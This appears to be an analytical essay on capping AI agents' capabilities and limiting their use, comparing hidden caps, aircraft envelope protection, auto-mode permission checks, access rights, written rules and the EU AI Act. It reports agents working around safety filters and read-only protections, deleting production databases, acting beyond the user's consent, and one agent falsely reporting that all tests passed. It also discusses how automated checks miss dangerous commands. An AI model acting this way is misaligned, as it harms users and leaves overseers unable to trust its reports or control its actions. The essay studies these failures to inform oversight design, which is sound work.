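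Fable 5 also launched with a cap that users couldn't see. When they asked for help building advanced language models, the system could give less effective answers. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized in a statement to Wired, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, for making "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests would from then on visibly switch to Opus 4.8. A hidden cap is especially bad for reliability because a user who gets poor work can't tell whether the task was too hard for the system or the cap had reduced the quality.

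### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI withheld advanced cyber capabilities from the public version of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that this version can review and patch code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program that shows how to exploit a flaw. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the advanced capabilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a tier of the company's program for cyber defenders.

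Access to such tiers depends on who the user is. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes an earlier OpenAI program in which individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a team, and researchers who needed the most permissive tools could apply for them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

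A cap can be part of the model or part of the software around it. In OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary version answered 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue removed the filters around the model, but the share rose only to 2% because OpenAI had trained Sol to refuse. To help vetted defenders with this work, OpenAI trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95%. A developer under commercial pressure can switch off a filter quickly, but may have to retrain a model to undo a learned refusal.

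OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't seem related to cybersecurity. The company also monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

### From misuse to reliability

Anthropic writes that Fable's safeguards "target misuse by bad actors". They sort requests by subject and block those where success could be dangerous. If a company asks Fable 5.1 to rebuild its billing system over a weekend without supervision, a filter for weapons and cyberattacks is not designed to block the request. Passing that job to a weaker model would make failure more likely. A filter meant to protect reliability would have to send hard tasks to a stronger model or to a person.

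Some of OpenAI's safeguards come closer, because they also cover agents that take unauthorized actions while working for an honest user. If the monitor detects such an action in ChatGPT or Codex, it can pause the task and ask the user to review it. In the API, the task stops. A check like this might have prevented Replit's agent from deleting a live database, but it wouldn't catch an agent that stays within its permissions and does the work badly.

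A cap also has to stop the system itself from working around it. Anthropic's internal monitoring found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

Training a model to stop when it is unsure addresses reliability more directly. Coding agents already stop to ask questions, but they can be poor at judging their chances of success, as Kaddour and colleagues found. Developers also have to decide how sure a model must be to continue. Anthropic tested its models on factual questions they had to answer from memory, scoring a right answer as plus one, a wrong answer as minus one, and declining to answer as zero. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its overall score was about the same.

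That scoring makes an answer worthwhile whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 90%. Suppose a new model answers 10 questions that the old one declined, and gets 5 right and 5 wrong. Its test score stays the same, but a user with those higher stakes gains 5 points and loses 45. A developer who trains for the test score could therefore produce a model that answers too many questions for high-stakes work.

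### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft designers have long disagreed about whether a user should be able to override a cap. In many modern airliners, computers between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail help keep the plane within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces it can safely handle. Airbus gives its planes hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which the pilot can exceed, though the controls get heavier and warnings sound.

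For example, an Airbus pilot can't pull more than 2.5 g, a load of 2.5 times the plane's weight. According to the aviation writer David Evans in *Safety in Avionics* (1999), the structure should withstand about 3.8 g. This leaves a safety factor of about 1.5 that pilots can't use up while the protection is working.

John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued that this design keeps planes out of situations that would require more than 2.5 g. He said few pilots experience anything close to that load in training, and a pilot who could add another half g might stall the plane.

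Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who led a study for the Air Line Pilots Association, presents the pilots' side in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999). He argues that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1993, an A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway and slid on the water. Its computers wouldn't allow reverse thrust until there was weight on both wheels, so the crew lost time and couldn't stop on the runway.

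Pilots also cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled more than 5 g during the dive, tearing pieces off the tail, but landed safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made that recovery impossible. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have descended to maintain its speed, and so wouldn't have gone into the dive.

Rogers and his colleagues tested what pilots do under each kind of limit by practicing emergency pull-ups in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. In the A330, they could pull the stick all the way back at once and let the computers keep the plane within its limits. In a normal descent with the landing gear and flaps up, the plane lost 40 feet of altitude this way, compared with 68 feet with a gentler pull.

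A harder pull also reduced the loss in the 777 in that configuration, from 80 feet to 60. But with the gear and flaps down, it increased the loss from 50 feet to 67. In one run, the pilot pulled up so steeply that the plane stopped climbing after gaining 900 feet.

Rogers concluded that pilots got more consistent results in the Airbus. The evaluators still preferred soft limits, in case of an emergency the designers hadn't expected, though Rogers calls this a subjective judgment. Only four pilots took part, and those who flew the A330 already had experience with the similar A320.

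Accident statistics don't settle the argument. Airbus (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents in the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. But it counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such protection, and newer planes differ from older ones in many other ways.

In the tests, pulling straight to the limit was the best technique in the A330, which suggests that people will work right at a hard limit if they trust it. An AI developer should therefore set a cap at a level that is safe for constant use. A soft limit relies more on the user's judgment, and programmers who approve almost every permission prompt might just as easily click through a warning that a task is difficult.

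A warning can also fail if people don't understand it. Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, note that pilots don't always understand what protection systems are doing. They had professional pilots try a control stick that uses force to signal how close the plane is to its limits.

### A cap on task length

Case 3 of the task-length model shows how a hard cap could improve reliability. As before, a failure does damage worth nine times the task's value, but the programmer bears only a ninth of that damage. With a 10-hour horizon, she chooses 4.54-hour tasks, which succeed 73% of the time.

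Now suppose the agent refuses any task that would take a person more than 45 minutes. She would like longer tasks, so she works right at the limit, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time. Her average gain per task, measured in hours of successful work, falls to about a third:

- without the cap: 4.54 × (0.73 − 0.27) ≈ 2.1
- with the cap: 0.75 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.7

Her customers bear a cost of eight times the task's value whenever it fails, so the cap reduces their average loss much more:

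- without the cap: 4.54 × 0.27 × 8 ≈ 9.8
- with the cap: 0.75 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.3

The table compares this cap with a weaker model whose horizon is so short that she chooses 45-minute tasks anyway.

| | No cap | Refuses tasks over 45 minutes | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1.65 hours |
| Task length | 4.54 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Chance of success | 73% | 95% | 73% |
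| Her gain per task | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Customers' loss per task | 9.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Net result | −7.7 | +0.4 | −1.3 |

The weaker system does less damage than the uncapped one only because its tasks are smaller. She still pushes it to a 27% failure rate, so the result is a net loss. To create a margin in this model, the developer has to keep the stronger system and restrict the tasks it accepts.

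That is difficult in practice because the agent has to judge a task's difficulty before doing it. If it mistakenly accepts 90-minute tasks, the success rate falls to 90% and the net gain almost disappears, though this is still far better than having no cap.

The programmer could also cut a 4.5-hour job into six pieces and submit them one after another. If she doesn't check the pieces, the chance that all six succeed is 0.95⁶, or about 73%, the same as before. The cap helps only if she checks the pieces as she goes or if each piece is useful on its own.

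### Would users accept a cap?

A developer might try to get the same result by publishing a low rating, but users could discover the true limit. To get the programmer to choose 45-minute tasks herself, the developer would have to claim a horizon of 1.65 hours instead of 10. She would then expect about 5 failures in 20 tasks but typically see only one. If the rating were accurate, her chance of seeing at most one failure would be under 2%, so she would have good reason to try longer tasks. An independent tester such as METR could show even sooner that the rating was too low.

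A developer can avoid this problem by publishing the true capability and openly enforcing a lower limit. Rogers describes an airline whose Airbus A319 engines can each produce 30,000 pounds of thrust, but the engine computers allow the pilot only 22,000. The limit works even if every pilot knows about it. The airline chose it to save fuel and reduce engine wear, so a lower rating can appeal to the buyer.

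Competition is a more serious threat to a cap. Under the 45-minute limit, the programmer loses about two thirds of her gain, so she has an incentive to switch to a rival's uncapped agent. That incentive grows as models improve. If both agents' horizons double to 20 hours, switching gains her about 3.5 hours' worth of work per task, up from 1.4.

Developers already face this pressure over misuse. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users were frustrated when OpenAI released Astra in stages, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and promised broader access soon. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was competing with Anthropic's Mythos when it offered its earlier cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders.

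Developers have kept important caps despite the complaints. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter but still blocks research that could help someone make a weapon, and the public version of Astra still refuses to write exploits. These examples are only partly reassuring, because most customers never wanted help with either. A cap for reliability would restrict the long tasks that many paying customers want most, so a developer probably couldn't keep a tight cap for long unless its main rivals had to adopt a similar one.

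Capping a system also leaves useful capability unused, which can be dangerous. Rogers compared two engine ratings for a simulated Boeing 777 that ran into a sudden change of wind during takeoff. In one of the wind patterns, the plane lost an average of 380 feet with 74,000 pounds of thrust per engine and 200 feet with 90,000 pounds. A thrust limit that saves money on ordinary flights could therefore cause a crash in a rare, sudden change of wind.

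An emergency override can recover some of that capability. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, the pilot can get extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar, a movement nobody would make by habit. An AI developer could require a similarly deliberate request, with a stated reason and a record of who made it. Most office and programming tasks are also less urgent than keeping a plane from hitting the ground, so they can wait for a person.

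The loss from an outdated cap may be modest too. If the agent's horizon doubles and the 45-minute limit stays in place, the net gain per task is still three quarters of what the best new limit would give.

A single cap can't suit tasks with different stakes. Suppose the programmer is building a prototype that nobody else uses, and a failure loses only the value of the task. The 45-minute limit then takes away 1.4 hours' worth of gain per task and protects nobody. In the model, the cap adds about 8 hours' worth of gain to each higher-stakes task. Capping all tasks is therefore worthwhile overall if more than about 15% of them have the higher stakes, although people with low-stakes work would still lose out to protect others.

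Applying different safeguards to different customers, as with Fable and Mythos, would reduce this unfairness. An operator that has good tests and backups, and compensates customers for mistakes, could get permission for longer tasks. But even for a vetted customer, the stakes can change from one task to the next. A programmer might work on a prototype in the morning and a live payment system in the afternoon. A developer could tell these jobs apart more easily by which files and databases the agent can change, and so restrict its access instead of its abilities.

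## Can use be limited instead?

A use limit restricts how people may run an AI system without changing the system's abilities. An operator might require a person's approval for each action, let an agent read a database but not change it, or end a chat after a fixed number of messages. An elevator's overload sensor meets three conditions that a use limit must also meet to protect a capability margin. It acts on whatever is using up the margin, people leave it switched on, and it keeps working after months of use. For an AI system, the margin may be used up by harder tasks, weaker supervision or wider access.

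### Human approval

If a system asks a person before each action, that person has a chance to stop an irreversible mistake before it happens. But many Claude Code users have bypassed these prompts at least once, and users approve 97% of the ones they see.

To test whether such approvals still catch dangerous commands, Anthropic ran its experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which an automated check decides instead of the user.

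| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so using both would have blocked just six more commands than the check alone. A human reviewer may therefore add little to the check.

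The testers' rate fell from about 17% to 5% as prompts accumulated, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing people who saw it earlier with people who saw it later. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester would see it.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work, though she might also be in more of a hurry. Anthropic, which was about to make auto mode the default, also had an interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The test also suited an automated check because the commands were plainly dangerous, while many real mistakes are dangerous only because of what the user meant.

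An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a harder test using 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate with deliberately ambiguous requests, though they caution that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

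Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

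These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions each include 63 cases of serious harm, all of them flagged. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although both groups are equally safe.

Users also choose different modes for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article about Anthropic's customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many people do this, manual sessions include more work that could damage a production system. However, auto mode sessions may run longer, which would bias a comparison of the two modes in the opposite direction.

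### More safety or more work?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model reviews most actions that could do real damage. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

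People have less reason to switch this check off than to switch off manual prompts. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. Since August, Anthropic has also stopped charging users on several plans for the extra processing.

The same convenience makes it easier to give an agent more work. In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic says a drawback of manual approval is that users can't start a large task and walk away. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Part of that increase is automatic, because the approval prompts were themselves interruptions. But an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, now runs three or four sessions at once, and one of his agents worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m.

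We can use the experiment's figures to estimate how much extra work would cancel the benefit. Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous commands a month. About 8.6 get through with manual approval, and about 1.1 with the automated check. If the user then gives the agent four times as much work of the same kind, about 4.4 get through. This cancels a little under half of the improvement, so Evans's f is about −0.44. With eight times as much work, total harm returns to about its original level, although each piece of work is still much safer than before.

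The check also does not limit task difficulty. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it would miss a subtle error in a billing program. A user who moves from one-hour jobs to overnight ones may be protected from a deleted database but still be giving the agent work at the limit of what it can reliably do. Nuro's team partly addresses this by giving its overnight agents tasks with a measurable score, which shows whether a change has helped.

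Some users give AI less autonomy where mistakes matter more to them. The Nuro engineer goes back to manual review before an agent comments on a colleague's code, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. This fits case 3 of the task-length model, in which people are more careful when a failure would be worse for them. However, Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most.

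Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester results suggest this will work only if they have little else to review. Users reject Claude's plans far more often than its permission requests, so an operator may get more protection from a few questions about the direction of the work than from many about single commands.

### Narrow access rights

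Restricting an agent's access can make a dangerous action impossible, so that no automated check has to recognize it. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants to find a productive way to run agents without giving them access to data or tools that could do harm.

A 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, shows what such a limit could prevent. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent, reportedly working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, deleted the production database and its backups. If the agent's credentials had worked only in staging, the same mistake would have destroyed test data instead. Narrower access could also have contained the damage in the Replit and Kiro cases.

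Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested an enforced limit. Three coding agents worked with their permission prompts off and could reach a simulated online service with some forbidden functions, such as a destructive command for administrators. A filter with no AI model in it blocked forbidden requests before they reached the service. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter stopped all of them. In runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times in 45.

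This is a small study by one author, who built the service and so knew in advance which functions to forbid. Companies often don't have a complete list of what to forbid, and it is easy to miss something. In this experiment, the test software accidentally left four AI vendors' access keys where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four. No agent used another vendor's key.

The agent must also be unable to change the limit. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave three AI models a coding task that required editing a file marked read-only. All three sometimes got around the protection, for instance by making the file writable. This kind of protection doesn't reliably stop an agent that has the authority to remove it.

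Keeping access narrow also takes continual work. Anthropic calls its sandbox, an isolated space where an agent can run commands, safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Each time, the user can save effort by granting more access than the task needs, and may never revoke it. Rasmussen described this drift, and the growing number of standing permissions in Claude Code looks like an example of it.

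Auto mode partly reverses that drift by ignoring standing permissions that would allow almost any command, though they apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Gusto goes further by routing its agents' connections to outside tools through a company-run system with tightly limited permissions, so a programmer in a hurry doesn't control the limit, as with the elevator.

Limiting an agent's access doesn't stop users from assigning it harder tasks, and may encourage them to, because failures do less harm. Like the free reviewer in case 3, narrow access could lead a programmer to move from 45-minute tasks to 4.5-hour ones. That can be sensible when the remaining harm falls only on her and she can undo it. It becomes dangerous if somebody later widens the agent's access and she keeps giving it the same long tasks.

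### Written instructions

A written instruction takes almost no effort to add and can cover things that access rights can't, such as "fix this bug but don't reorganize the file," though it limits use only if the agent follows it.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much explicit limits on permission matter. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's production passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the old-looking file. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 such requests, identical except that one included a block of text headed "Scope of consent" that set out what the user had authorized.

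| Model running in Claude Code | Out-of-scope actions with the consent block | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The first row became the best known. The researchers removed a whole block that spelled out the boundaries, which is more than most users would write, but Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news article, attributes the change to a single sentence about getting the user's consent. The researchers describe these scenarios as especially sensitive to that block. When they varied the files, the wording and other features together, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

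The software around the model made a larger difference. In 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, with its permission checks off, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. OpenHands completed about as many tasks, although the researchers left out its runs that timed out. An operator can therefore do more to keep the model in scope by building a pause into the product than by asking the model to be careful.

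Vague requests are a harder test of how well an agent infers limits. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 2,208 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agents acted, they affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary. Only one in 32 requests was both fully explicit and low-stakes, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the agents were almost as willing to act when the request involved a shared or production system, where a mistake would do more harm.

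Even an explicit ban works better on some models than on others. Lim and Neo cut off real coding sessions partway through and had another AI model continue them in the user's role, so that the agent would have little reason to suspect a test. After they added a written rule against bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, while Kimi K3 continued. An operator who switches models therefore has to retest the same rules.

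Agents can also break a simple instruction by misjudging the situation. Playtech reports that in a test Anthropic described in October 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before submitting it. It submitted the form, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.

An agent can also cause problems by following a rule too closely. Dhuri gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules. One rule told them to protect against processing the same request twice, and another told them to do exactly what the task asked. On some tasks the two conflicted. Codex followed the first, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Operators who add a rule after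 every incident may make such conflicts more common.

Dhuri also found three attempts to cross a boundary without the file and two with it, far too few to show whether the rules helped. A test of whether the rules lost their effect over a three-step task was inconclusive.

### Limits on spending, volume and session length

A limit on quantity doesn't require anyone to judge whether an action is dangerous. A $20 spending cap per job stops an agent that has spent hours trying to repair its own mistake, but it does little against a quick, cheap error. The PocketOS agent took nine seconds to delete the database, according to a first-hand account that Qu and colleagues cite.

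A spending cap may even encourage longer tasks, since it removes the unpredictable bills that make some developers hold back. Their spending would stay limited, but the longer tasks would bring the system closer to the limit of what it can do reliably.

Volume caps can limit damage more directly. Anthropic describes a long session on its own systems in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software. Auto mode caught the command. If an operator required further approval for agents to stop more than 20 pods, such a command would affect only about 1% of the pods even if auto mode missed it.

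An operator can also limit the volume of work to what its reviewers can check. In the opening example of an overloaded reviewer, that would mean capping the agent at the 20 jobs a day she can check. The cap would keep the work within the limits of her attention, but a company that wants to double its output would probably be quick to remove it.

After users drew strange and hostile replies from its Bing chatbot, Microsoft found that this could happen in sessions of 15 or more questions. In February 2023 it limited people to 5 questions per chat and 50 per day. It raised the limits to 6 and 60 four days later, and had raised them to 30 and 300 by June. The limit per chat had gone from a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported problems to twice that length. The new limit left a safety margin only if the chatbot had improved enough to stay stable for more than 30 questions.

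The two Bing limits also seem to have had different purposes. A new chat clears the earlier messages, so the limit per chat addressed the problem Microsoft had described. Ten separate chats of 5 questions should confuse the model no more than one, so the daily limit did less to prevent this, though it restricted how much computing power each person could use.

AI companies set many of today's usage limits to save computing power, and they often sell larger allowances. These limits may happen to prevent some overuse, but paying for a larger allowance doesn't make long sessions safer. Companies also have good reason to raise the limits when computing gets cheaper. A limit meant for safety should instead depend on the stakes and on tests of how the system behaves near the limit.

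Long conversations remained a problem after Bing. In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade," as quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. The company said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but eventually give an answer that went against its safeguards.

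OpenAI has since worked on making the safeguards hold up in longer conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that emerges gradually. This avoids a serious drawback of a fixed length limit, which could cut off a person in distress. But it gives no protection when the model fails to recognize the risk, whereas a length limit applies to every conversation.

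In a July 2026 post, OpenAI describes a temporary limit on an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. It first allowed only limited, monitored use, which revealed unwanted behavior that its earlier tests had missed. It then paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under continued monitoring. OpenAI could lift the limit without simply giving up the safety margin because it now had tests for the failures that had led to the pause.

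### What the EU AI Act requires

The operators in these examples could remove their limits at any time. The EU AI Act will legally require some limits on use, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to screen job applicants, decide who gets credit or run critical infrastructure, and safety components in products such as medical devices. A coding agent that maintains ordinary business software would usually fall outside these rules.

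The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of both the system's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse," meaning use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behavior. For example, drivers have for years used driving systems meant for highways on city streets, so a carmaker could hardly claim that such use was unforeseeable.

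Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's purpose, the accuracy shown in testing, and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. These instructions come close to a published rated capability with an operating domain. Article 26 then requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A company that switched a hiring tool from sorting applications to rejecting candidates on its own could break the law even if no applicant complained.

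The Act also covers some systems whose makers never intended a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants takes on the provider's duties. It can't rely on the original developer to have assessed that use.

The rules on supervision are less precise. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no general limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A company could appoint a trained reviewer, give her 500 recommendations a day, and end up with approvals as careless as those in Anthropic's experiment. A regulator might decide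 that this wasn't effective oversight, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking these duties is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This gives deployers a reason to keep a limit even when removing it would save money.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review. The first delay is 16 months. If time horizons kept growing at METR's January estimate of sixfold every nine months, they would grow about 24-fold in that time, and deployers would have many more chances to give these systems harder work before the duties begin.
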